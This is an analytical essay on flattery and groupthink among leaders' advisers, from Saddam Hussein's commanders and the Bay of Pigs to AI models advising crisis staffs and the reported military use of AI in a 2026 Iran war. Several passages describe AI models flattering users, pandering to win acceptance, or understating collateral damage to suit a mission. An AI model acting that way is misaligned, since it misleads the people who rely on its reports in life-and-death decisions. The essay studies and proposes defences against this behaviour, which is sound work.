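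In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. The other ministers then all insisted that Saddam stay in power, according to the man who ran Iraq's military industries, a relative of the dead minister.

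Saddam still wanted accurate reports, at least some of the time. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translations of his recorded meetings. In July 1984 he told air force officers that the truth satisfied him, "even the painful one", and complained that his commanders kept things from him. He questioned ordinary soldiers at the front for the same reason. But his ministers had already seen what could happen to someone who spoke frankly when invited to. In the spring of 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil admitted that the leadership had hidden how low the army's morale had sunk. Saddam asked whether people had been afraid or shy, and Kamil said they had been both.

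General Raad Hamdani described how one rebuke from Saddam could silence others. At a conference in December 1995, Hamdani argued that American air power had made Iraq's heavy divisions useless and that the army should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious, and the other speakers rewrote their talks. About two days later, the air force was due to report that a lack of parts and training would put it out of action by the end of 1996, but it reported instead that it would be stronger by then. In December 2002, a few months before the American invasion, some commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about the army. His secretary told them beforehand, "You must make him happy", and they lied again.

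Iraqi officials told much of this to American interviewers after losing the war, when it suited them to blame Saddam. The tapes are better evidence, although Woods and colleagues caution that the collection is incomplete and that the speakers may have been lying or mistaken. Some officers told Saddam the truth, but it had no effect. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, warned him in September 1990 that Iraq would lose a war with the United States. Saddam ended the meeting before Khazraji had finished and later fired him. The Joint Center doubts that even fully accurate information would have prevented disaster.

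Saddam also demanded raw information from his intelligence services without analysis, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. An AI model could have supplied the analysis that an officer might have been afraid to give, but it would have relied on reports written by frightened officers. Given the air force's revised report, it would probably have concluded that the air force was recovering.

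### What changes when the adviser is an AI

An AI model's clearest advantage over Saddam's officers is that a leader cannot threaten its job or family, or tempt it with the prospect of becoming a minister. The company that built the model may be easier to pressure, because it may want government contracts or worry about its regulators, and this could eventually affect how it trains the model.

Ambition can also make people disagree. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a subordinate may defy a superior to look talented when only the subordinate knows how good their own information is. An official who warned against a disastrous war, for example, may have a better career afterwards. A model has no such reputation to build, so it lacks this career reason to dissent as well as the career reason to flatter.

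An adviser without selfish motives can still give slanted advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who wants nearly everything the leader wants but gives no weight to what the leader would gain by rejecting every proposal. Under some conditions, the adviser recommends the option that looks better on its face, even if both would prefer the results of another. An adviser who thought the sinking required some response, for example, might expect the president to reject a joint naval patrol as weak and do nothing. The adviser might then recommend a limited strike because the president would accept it. If a developer rewarded a model whenever people took its advice, the model could learn to do the same.

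Human flatterers sometimes reveal their real opinions. Research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald, described in INSEAD Knowledge, found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent that person. Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* reports that such managers were also more likely to admit to criticising the chief executive to journalists. This disloyalty can be useful, because a board or a parliament may learn from it that the leader's apparent supporters have doubts. A sycophantic model may have no hidden opinion to reveal. Its conversations may leave records, but those help only if someone other than the leader can read them.

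An AI model can't resign in protest. Cyrus Vance resigned as US secretary of state in April 1980 over the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and Robin Cook left the British cabinet in March 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. Neither resignation stopped the operation, so resignation is a weaker check than it sounds. Still, people take it seriously partly because the minister gives something up. A model can refuse to help plan a strike, but it loses nothing by refusing, and the cabinet may never hear of the refusal.

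Courtiers compete for time with the leader, which gives power to whoever controls access to him. Saddam's secretary and his son Qusay both kept realistic assessments from him. A president with an AI model on a tablet can bypass such people at any hour. That could be valuable, but it also removes a delay in which new information could arrive. If the president has to wait twenty minutes for an ambassador to come to the phone, the navy might send a second report in the meantime.

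When the president consults an AI alone at three in the morning, there is also nobody else to notice flattery. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) found in *Too Naïve to Lead*, across studies with 4,612 participants in total, that people often thought leaders who granted favours to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people recognise flattery more readily when someone else is receiving it. A minister in the room might therefore notice that the staff paper just repeats the president's opinion, and the president might be embarrassed to rely on it.

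The AI's strongest advantage is that its bias is much easier to measure. Staff can run a paired-prompt test on a model hundreds of times before a crisis begins, but they can't do that to a defence minister, who would remember the earlier questions. However, staff would have to repeat the test after every update, because a model's behaviour can change overnight, as GPT-4o's did. By contrast, a president who has worked with the same admiral for years knows roughly which way the admiral leans.

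### Choosing an adviser who agrees

Saddam preferred commanders who were loyal or related to him, and most of the competent ones did not last. Not every powerful person chooses people this way. Park et al. expected colleagues of lower social standing to be the most likely to flatter high-status chief executives, but those executives were no more likely than others to appoint such people or seek them out.

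A leader could end up with a sycophantic model without looking for one. Suppose that half the available models are frank and half are agreeable. When the president is mistaken, a frank model still agrees 30 per cent of the time and an agreeable one 80 per cent of the time. The president drops any model that disagrees and tries another. After three questions on which the president is mistaken, 2.7 per cent of the frank models would remain (0.3³), compared with 51.2 per cent of the agreeable ones (0.8³). About 95 per cent of the remaining models would therefore be agreeable, and the president might think that they were simply the ones with good judgement.

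The same thing can happen with human advisers, but more slowly. Dismissing an army chief attracts attention and requires the president to find a successor whom the army will accept, whereas switching to another model takes a few seconds. The president may not even need to switch, because he or she can tell the assistant to leave out objections, or an aide can add that instruction to the system prompt. A written instruction would at least leave evidence for an investigator to read, whereas historians know what Saddam's secretary told the commanders only because someone later described it.

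Several things may limit this kind of selection. Security officials may approve only one or two models for sensitive work, and a busy president may not care enough to compare them. Some leaders may also prefer a less agreeable model, as nearly half the participants did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. There is little public evidence on how heads of government choose their models. The simplest precaution would be to have someone else choose and configure the model before a crisis, and to prevent the president from replacing it during one.

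### Hearing from a machine what no subordinate dares to say

An AI model might also give a leader what Saddam asked his officers for in 1984. It has no reason to be afraid, and a leader can accept its correction without losing face in front of subordinates. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that people can be receptive to unwelcome points from a chatbot.

This works only if the model has the information that subordinates are hiding. In 1995 it could have warned Saddam that American aircraft would destroy his tanks, because that was public knowledge. But in early 1991 it could not have told him how low morale had fallen among his troops in Kuwait unless the commanders hiding this from him had given the model that information.

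The leader also has to be willing to believe it. In November 1995, Saddam's staff gave him a study of American air power, apparently using figures from a published American report. On the tape he disputes the study's methods, worries about its effect on soldiers' morale and complains that it gives the enemy "a free advertisement". It is hard to see why he would have accepted the same figures from a machine. He had once ridiculed a well-read officer for "thinking like an American", and he could have dismissed a model built by an American company even more easily. Other governments might have a better reason to distrust a foreign model, since they can't be sure how its developer trained it.

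Leaders will confide in a model only if they trust that nobody else can read the conversation. According to his secretary, Saddam came to believe that UN inspectors had bugged his palaces, and he increasingly held meetings outside.

So an AI adviser would probably be least useful to a tyrant who punishes bad news. It might be more useful to an elected president who wants the truth but whose staff are too polite or ambitious to tell it. Flattered chief executives seem to have been in a similar position. They had the bad news but may have had no one to tell them that their own strategy had caused it. An AI adviser could tell them, unless its training had taught it to take the user's side.

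Privacy makes an unwelcome answer easier for a leader to hear, but also easier to ignore. If the model's answer is that a mine may have sunk the ship, the president can delete the conversation, and the defence minister will never know the question came up. A president who wanted to use the answer well could read it in private and then show it to the minister.

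## Groupthink, and dissent in a crisis staff that uses AI

The president read the staff paper alone, but most governments would hold a meeting to decide on a strike. There, the defence minister, the admiral or the ambassador could point out that nobody knows what sank the ship. But groups of capable people have sometimes failed to raise points this obvious, and the best-known explanation is groupthink.

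### Janis's theory

In April 1961 a CIA-organised brigade of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within three days. President Kennedy later asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, Irving Janis blamed the way the group worked rather than a lack of intelligence, since few American governments had contained so much talent. He defined groupthink as how people think when a close group wants agreement so much that it stops appraising the alternatives realistically.

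Ramon Aldag (2022), in a critical article also called *Groupthink*, lists Janis's conditions for groupthink. The group has to be fairly close. The risk is higher if it is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of comparing options, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members have little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. A president's inner circle on the night of the sinking could easily meet most of these conditions.

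Janis described eight symptoms, with examples from the Bay of Pigs and from Lyndon Johnson's decisions on Vietnam:

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's group believed it could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Rationalising away warnings | Some of Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if it didn't, another four weeks would |
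| Belief in the group's own morality | Johnson's group scored bombing targets on a checklist that included civilian deaths, which Janis suspected made its members feel justified |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Kennedy's advisers never questioned the CIA's assumption that Castro's forces were weak |
| Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted one sceptical aide with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
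| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger opposed the invasion in a memorandum but said little in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two senior secretaries held very different assumptions about the plan, which nobody brought out |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had decided and that he should not push any further |

One silent adviser is not enough to diagnose groupthink. Janis later insisted on finding nearly all the symptoms, along with the conditions that produce them and the poor decision-making that follows.

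Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and mostly the same advisers responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba. They chose a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Janis credited changes Kennedy had made to the group's procedures. Partly from this case, he recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at the start, ask every member to act as a critic, bring in outside experts, split the group into subgroups, and hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before the final choice.

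### How groupthink differs from flattery

A yes-man hides his disagreement because agreeing benefits him, while someone affected by groupthink may no longer notice that he disagrees. Janis thought that members of a close group are less afraid of being punished for speaking out, but feel a stronger urge to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

A secret ballot could in principle distinguish groupthink from fear of speaking up. Saddam Hussein's commanders would probably have given a bleaker account of the army if nobody could trace their answers, but a group that had convinced itself that a plan was good would vote for it even in secret.

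*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved members who agreed in public without being convinced. Schlesinger, for example, would presumably have voted against the Bay of Pigs invasion in a secret ballot. So even Janis's most famous example of groupthink seems to have been partly a case of people not voicing their doubts.

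How an AI could help the president's staff depends on whether any of them privately doubt the strike. An official with doubts needs a safe way to raise them, and could ask a model to list objections and then pass the list on. If nobody has doubts, the objections have to come from someone or something outside the group.

### Objections to the theory

Janis built his theory from four American fiascos (Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and two successes, and he already knew how each had turned out. Such a sample can't show that a desire for agreement causes failure, because most cabinets may seek agreement whether they fail or succeed.

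The missile crisis may not be a complete success either. McCauley argued that the group first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which looked like groupthink, and then carefully debated what form it should take. The president's staff could likewise discuss thoroughly which target to hit without ever asking whether the neighbour had attacked.

Experiments have given the theory little support. Aldag describes a 2000 study by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people playing roles in a decision exercise. Two held, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Other research found that members of close groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people feel safer disagreeing with friends. But Janis meant his theory for decisions made under severe stress, and role-playing is far less stressful than a real crisis.

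In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored the group dynamics of ten historical cases from published accounts and compared them with an ideal pattern of groupthink. Their results matched Janis's sorting of his cases into good and bad. They also found that groupthink was linked to faults in organisation and procedure, but not to closeness within the group or to a stressful situation. Those accounts were written after the outcomes were known, so hindsight could have coloured the descriptions.

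Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs later weakened Janis's reading of his main cases as well. They suggest that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options largely by how much each might hurt them politically and damage their reputations. If so, a more argumentative staff might not have changed much. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another explanation, a "runaway norm" that escalated within the group. In a crisis staff, that could mean officials competing to sound tougher than one another.

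The parts of groupthink theory about procedure have held up best. Esser reports a 1987 study, co-written by Janis, of 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. The more defects there were in how American presidents and their advisers reached decisions, the worse the results tended to be for US interests and the more international conflict increased. The hardest crises may produce both rushed decisions and bad results, so this doesn't prove that better procedure would have helped. But the pattern is a decent reason to worry about leaders who announce their view early and groups that examine only one option. The evidence that friendship among advisers is dangerous is much weaker.

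### Which advisers speak, and whether groups are calmer

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub asked whether hawkish advisers lead to more hawkish decisions. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, involving 1,134 speakers. Since they couldn't survey these people, they used a model trained on surveys of American foreign-policy elites to estimate each speaker's hawkishness from background details such as education, military experience and political party. They also classified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force.

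Meetings produced more conflictual decisions when hawkish advisers did more of the talking. With other factors held constant, the expected number of these decisions rose from about 0.13 per meeting with the most dovish mix of advice to about 0.41 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic relationship with the decisions, although eight presidents are too few to settle that.

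The pattern remained when Jost and colleagues adjusted for the subject of the discussion and compared meetings within the same administration, which is evidence against the possibility that presidents simply invite hawks when they are already planning something hawkish. Hawkishness also varied far more among advisers within an administration than between administrations, which suggests that presidents did not just appoint people who shared their outlook. Participants debated in 64 per cent of a sample of the meetings, so these advisers were much freer to disagree than Saddam's were. Presidents did sometimes exclude critics, however. Johnson shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

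If advisers' leanings matter this much, a sycophantic AI could change what a group decides by adding the president's own leaning to the advice. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for doves to 1 for hawks, the human advisers average 0.5 and the president is at 0.8. An AI that echoes the president and supplies a third of the advice would raise the average to 0.6. Under a dovish president at 0.2, it would lower the average to 0.4. In both cases, the AI would weaken the influence of human advisers whose leanings differ from the president's. This assumes that an AI's advice carries as much weight as a minister's, which nobody has tested.

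Researchers have also tested whether groups correct their members' biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments with groups on three tendencies that can make people more hawkish: taking bigger risks when they are losing, assuming that someone who harmed them did so on purpose, and discounting an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals. Putting one member in charge made no significant difference compared with letting everyone decide as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

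The Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call* (2022) adds that groups may sometimes take even greater risks than individuals when they are losing. The participants joined online and had no ships or sailors to lose, so a real cabinet with expert members might do better. But the results give reason to doubt that the president's staff will calm the president down. The president assumed on the night of the sinking that the harm was deliberate, and everyone who joins the meeting may be inclined to assume the same.

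The two studies are consistent. Adding people to a group can offset its bias if they lean the other way, as doves do among hawks, but not if they share the bias.

### Five advisers and one model

The same reasoning applies when all the advisers consult the same AI. Suppose the president asks five of them whether the neighbour will retaliate. The odds are even to begin with, and each adviser has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

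| | Chance that the majority is right | Confidence justified if all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent opinions | 84% | 99% |
| Five copies of one model's answer | 70% | 70% |

Five people working independently rarely all make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they have all copied one answer, they will agree whether it is right or wrong. The president sees the same agreement in both cases, and could be 99 per cent sure of something that has a 30 per cent chance of being false.

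Sharing a model does not necessarily make the staff less accurate. If the model were right 85 per cent of the time, five advisers who copied it would serve the president about as well as five who formed independent opinions. But the president would still be overconfident, because the five answers would look like five pieces of evidence instead of one.

In practice advisers would add some judgement of their own, so their errors would only partly overlap. Suppose each one estimates how many missiles the neighbour could fire back, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Averaging n such estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

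n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, five advisers are worth about 1.7 independent ones and fifty are worth just under two, so adding people hardly helps once everyone relies on the same model.

It is not known how strongly the errors in a real crisis staff would overlap. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research, published in March 2026, which found that widespread use of language models can make people's thinking more alike and reinforce dominant ways of reasoning. Morteza Dehghani, one of the researchers, told the outlet that AI-written text also "washes away signals about who the author is". If a model had polished an admiral's memo, for example, the president would have more trouble recognising the admiral's habitual caution in it.

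Officials who use the same model may get different answers, since models often vary from one run to the next, and that variation could mislead them. If three officials receive differently worded cases for a strike and one receives a case for waiting, all four answers may still rest on the same training and the same incomplete report from the navy, even if the exchange feels like a real debate between four analysts. Models from different companies should help to the extent that they make different mistakes, which staff could test beforehand on past crises.

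### From the leader's draft to a consensus

An AI model can also spread the president's view through the staff. Suppose the president forwards the staff paper from three in the morning to the ministries for comment. An official at the defence ministry asks a model to expand the military section, one at the foreign ministry asks it for the diplomatic case, and a third asks for a one-page summary of everything received so far. By dawn the president has four documents that treat the attack as a fact, although no one has learned anything new about the wreck.

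Each step can make the next one worse. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models tend to give weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight if the source seems credible. A paper from the president's office will look credible, and one that two ministries have apparently endorsed will look even more credible. Letting models check each other's work may not help, since two copies of o4-mini working together readily kept funding a failing investment.

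Janis's illusion of unanimity depended on people staying silent. Here the officials may not even know that they had something to say, because they asked the model to improve a draft, and it did. A model that summarises incoming messages could also keep dissent from reaching the group, as a mindguard does. Before the Bay of Pigs, Secretary of State Dean Rusk failed to pass on the strong objections of three officials outside the group. If a summary reduces an ambassador's warning to half a sentence because it doesn't fit the other messages, the president loses the same kind of information, even though nobody decided to withhold it.

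Staff can guard against some of this by sending the ministries the navy's original report and a question, and holding back the president's draft until the ministries have replied. Each ministry should also say where its facts came from, so that the president can see that four papers rest on one report.

### Would another objection have helped?

An AI model can produce ten objections to a strike in seconds, but a shortage of objections was only part of the problem in the Bay of Pigs decision. Schlesinger had put his objections in writing. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to speak against the plan, then moved on without asking the group to respond. He could have passed over a list of objections from an AI model at least as easily. Kennedy asked plenty of sceptical questions himself, but when another member tentatively expressed a doubt, he let the CIA's representatives rebut it immediately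 instead of finding out whether others shared it.

However, none of the advisers challenged the CIA planners' assumptions that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was too weak to contain a small brigade, and that he could not suppress an uprising. All three were wrong. A model that listed what had to be true for the plan to succeed could well have identified them, even without secret intelligence. In the president's case, the first assumption on such a list would be that the neighbour sank the ship.

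An AI model is probably more useful for finding unexamined assumptions than for reinforcing objections that people have already made. What the staff do about an assumption once someone has noticed it depends on how the leader runs the meeting.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that a leader should hear competing options from people who actually favour them. A member of the leader's staff would manage the debate and make sure each serious option had a capable advocate. George thought the system would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable influence, expertise, information and analytical support, if the leader took part, and if there was enough time for a real exchange.

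With analytical support from AI, a foreign minister with two tired aides could produce a case for a joint inquiry as thorough as the defence ministry's case for a strike. The minister would still lack the defence ministry's sonar data and its influence over the president. If both sides used the same model, they might also share its blind spots, even while arguing vigorously about everything else.

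Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet in a crisis. AI speeds up drafting, which could leave more time for argument, but a president who has a polished paper within minutes may see no reason to wait for the other advocates. The results from Jost and colleagues suggest that who gets to speak and for how long matters, so somebody should be responsible for keeping the options balanced even when the president is impatient.

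### Devil's advocates, human and artificial

Where no one supports the other side, a leader can assign someone to argue for it. Janis recommended giving at least one member this job at every meeting that weighs policy options. But his account of President Johnson's advisers shows that the role can become a ritual. The group tolerated doubters as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. By jokingly calling an aide "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" before the aide spoke, Johnson signaled that the others needn't take the objections seriously. Jost and colleagues note that a leader who has already decided can include such a "domesticated dissenter" to create an appearance of debate.

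In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an appointed devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three. A likely reason is that a sincere objection is itself evidence. If an admiral who usually supports the president opposes a strike, something about the strike must have worried the admiral. When an advocate would have objected to any plan, the group can learn only from the argument itself.

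This weakness applies fully to an AI told to disagree. Its disagreement is as uninformative as a flatterer's agreement, because it would have disagreed whatever the facts were. It can still raise useful points. "A mine would also explain this damage, so ask the divers" is a good point whoever makes it. But staff should present it to the president as a point to check, not as an independent expert's opinion that the strike is wrong.

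In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with recommendations from an AI system while a language model argued against either those recommendations or the majority's opinion. Only some versions of this devil's advocate could hold a conversation. The advocates that challenged the AI's recommendations showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when they should and ignore it otherwise. They usually didn't make the task feel much more demanding.

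That is mildly encouraging for a crisis staff, because it suggests having a second model attack the first model's paper. Directing the criticism at a machine would also spare the president's pride. But the groups in the experiment had no commander present whose preferred option was under attack, and no careers were at stake.

### A "Chief Skeptic"

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired US Army officers who work at the Army's staff college, propose designing an AI "Chief Skeptic" whose main purpose would be to give national-security leaders structured dissent. It would use analysis of competing hypotheses, an intelligence method in which analysts list several explanations and check every piece of evidence against each of them, instead of gathering support for the one they favour. It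 would also reject vague phrases such as "it's likely" and require a probability.

The method would suit the sinking well:

| Evidence | If a torpedo sank the ship | If a mine sank the ship |
|---|---|---|
| The ship sank suddenly | Fits | Fits |
| The neighbour also claims the reef | Fits | Fits |
| The neighbour denies involvement | Fits | Fits |
| A hydrophone recorded a torpedo's motor | Fits | Hard to explain |

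The first three rows are all the evidence the president has that night, and they do little to distinguish the two explanations. The president may feel that the evidence against the neighbour is piling up, when most of it would look the same if a mine had sunk the ship. The last row is hypothetical and shows the kind of evidence the navy should look for.

Woolley and McConnell argue for their proposal but do not test it, and some of their claims are too confident. They write that such a system would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because the theory that Saddam was bluffing explained the lack of evidence better. The system might have raised that theory, but it might not have persuaded officials who had already chosen a policy. The proposal itself describes the intelligence services before that war as working to justify a decision.

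They also call the AI partner "incorruptible". A model has no career to advance, but an aide who finds it irritating could soften its instructions or switch it off. Asking for numbers can also backfire. If the sceptic's estimates drift towards the president's view, "a 70 per cent chance of success" will sound more authoritative than "it's likely" without being better founded. So someone other than the president needs to control the system, and staff need to compare its past estimates with what happened.

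If an AI used as a sceptic objects to every plan, including doing nothing, officials will soon learn to skim its objections. It would be more useful if it ranked them, stated what evidence would answer each one, and reported when it had found no serious flaw.

### The order of the questions

Nearly all of these remedies work better if people ask the model before they know what the leader thinks. When a report of a sunken ship arrives, the duty officer could give the model the navy's facts without any opinion, ask for possible explanations and options, and file the answer. The advisers would write down their own estimates before reading it. The president would read both the answer and the estimates, and speak last.

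This keeps the advisers' opinions independent of the model and of one another, so their agreement is better evidence. In the earlier example, it raises the chance that the majority is right from 70 to 84 per cent. It also leaves a record of whether the advice changed after the president spoke.

The routine has to run automatically, because on the night of the sinking the president was typing before anyone else had arrived. It also can't completely hide what the president wants. Advisers who have worked for a hawkish president for years already know, and a model may be able to infer it from stored conversations or the president's public speeches. Staff could use an assistant without access to stored conversations and leave the country's name out of the question, although an informed reader could often guess the country.

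Even a well-timed objection needs a reply, so a crisis staff could require a named official to answer the main objection in writing before anyone sends the order to strike. If the objection is that a mine may have sunk the ship, the official might cite the divers' first report or explain why the navy can't wait for it. The rule should include a time limit, because the neighbour may in fact have a submarine near the reef that could attack the second patrol ship, which is still at sea.

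## Military use of AI advice and the claim about the 2026 Iran war

The argument's third premise is that leaders or their staffs consult AI assistants on decisions about using force or making concessions. Armed forces use language models in war, but nearly all the publicly known uses concern how to fight, such as which targets to hit first. There is much less evidence that models have advised governments on whether to fight. The best-known supposed example, the American and Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is a weak one.

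### From target lists to advice on war

American forces chose targets in Iran with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's Claude. Commanders can ask for a list of missile batteries or senior officers ranked by importance and get a new list within minutes of a strike. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war.

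An officer who asks for such a list usually has orders to attack already. Sycophancy could still do harm then. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that understates likely collateral damage because accurate estimates would complicate the mission. But that would affect how the war was fought after someone else had decided to start it.

In one of the campaign's deadliest errors, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials thought human error was the most likely cause, though Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a part. The error doesn't look like sycophancy, because an outdated map would mislead users regardless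 of what they hoped to hear.

Other reported uses come closer to advice on whether to fight. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". A battle simulation might estimate how many aircraft it takes to disable a radar network, or whether Iran's government would survive the first week. An estimate of the second kind could easily influence a decision to go to war. But The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says the details of how Claude contributed to planning, simulations and assessments are not public. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) says the Pentagon had not clarified them.

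AI may also make war more likely just by making it easier. For *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Angelo (2026) interviewed Craig Jones, a lecturer on war and conflict at Newcastle University. Jones thinks the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have been almost impossible at that speed and scale without AI. If so, AI gave the president more options regardless of what it advised, and a model that wasn't sycophantic could have done the same.

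Donald Trump's questions to Grok about Venezuela are the clearest public case of a leader consulting a chatbot on a possible use of force. Angelo reports that Grok's maker, xAI, has also reached a deal to put the model into the Pentagon's classified systems. There is less public evidence about foreign ministries' use of AI. Premise 3 therefore looks well supported for military planners, plausible for some leaders, and mostly speculative for diplomats.

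### Warnings to armed forces

Researchers worried about sycophantic military AI before the Iran war. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, published *Digital Yes-Men* in June 2025. *New publication: "Digital yes-men"* (2025), a summary from Kwik's research centre, the Asser Institute, gives the example of an officer who hopes that no civilians remain near a target. The model reports that the area is clear, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. According to the summary, the Dutch army is developing its own assistant, DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime.

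Kwik proposes two main kinds of remedy. The first is technical and involves training models on conversations in which someone challenges a wrong assumption, and penalising answers that agree with a user's inaccurate view. The second is user training, which teaches officers about the risk and how to avoid wording that tends to trigger agreement. He argues that armed forces need both, because changes to the model can never remove sycophancy completely. He also suggests tools and procedures to limit the damage when a model still gives sycophantic answers.

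The technical remedy suits targeting better than strategy. Someone can often find out later whether a family was in a targeted building, so a developer can collect examples of right and wrong answers and penalise the wrong ones. Such examples are much harder to collect for strategic questions, such as whether a government will fall if its leader dies, because wars are few and each is different.

User training is likely to work better if it changes what officers type. Warning labels did not reduce a sycophantic adviser's influence, but rephrasing opinions as questions made models considerably less sycophantic. An army can teach its officers to ask "who is in this building?" instead of typing "confirm that this building is empty", but it has no authority to train a head of government, who may need the training most.

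*Digital Yes-Men* is a theoretical paper and doesn't measure how often military systems flatter their users. Neither does a warning published a year later, on 9 June 2026, in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. Liu (2026) describes it in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The *PLA Daily* article called models' tendency to endorse users' errors a "severe threat" at a time when the armed forces were rapidly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. It argued that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and so make strategic miscalculation more likely.

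The Chinese article is some evidence for premise 3, since it describes generative AI as already entering command and intelligence work. The concern exists on both sides of a possible war, which matters because a little extra confidence on each side can rule out a deal, as in the reef bargaining example. Neither side could see that the other's confidence came from AI advice.

### The "AI psychosis" article

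In late March 2026, about three weeks into the war, claims began to circulate that sycophantic AI had helped lead the United States into it. The fullest version, and apparently the source of several others, is *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, an article by Mohammed Omar on House of Saud, a prolific website about Saudi affairs. Omar opens with a list of failed predictions. He writes that "AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse" and that logistics models forecast that American forces would secure the Strait of Hormuz in 12 hours. He argues that models trained on human feedback had mirrored the planners' optimism.

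The public evidence does not show that AI sycophancy contributed to the war. Central Command reportedly used Claude for simulations, and human-feedback training can make models agreeable. The optimists were also wrong, since Iran's government survived and the strait became one of the war's main problems. Showing a link would require a simulation's output, the prompt that produced it, some sign that a neutral prompt would have given a more pessimistic answer, and evidence that the result reached the people who chose war. None of this is public. Claims about what the simulations projected are hard to reconcile with The Soufan Center's account, in which the details of the simulations remain undisclosed.

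It is also unclear whose opinion a sycophantic model inside Central Command would have echoed. Its users were presumably analysts and planners, and some of them may have doubted that the war would be quick. The model would have reinforced those doubts. It could have reinforced the president's optimism only if its users shared that optimism or wrote prompts that assumed it.

The optimism is weak evidence that AI flattered the planners, because leaders were overconfident about wars long before language models existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that planning for a war like this one is over-optimistic 90 per cent of the time when AI has flattered the planners and 80 per cent of the time when it hasn't. Someone who put the chance of flattery at 20 per cent should raise that estimate only to 22 per cent on learning that the planning was over-optimistic.

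Omar also cites a January 2026 strategy from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and says it ordered the removal of AI safety guardrails. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Removing those limits would let the military use a model for more kinds of work, but it would not necessarily make the model agree with its users more.

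As the story spread, it came to look better supported than it was. *Costly reliance* (2026), an opinion column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said on 4 April that AI models had made extremely optimistic predictions before the war, and attributed this only to "news reports". Its list resembles Omar's. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* repeated the argument from an analysis it did not name, and added "whatever the specific details of how AI was used in those deliberations", although the claim depends on those details. Three articles like these may amount to one piece of evidence, just as five advisers who all copied the same model's answer do.

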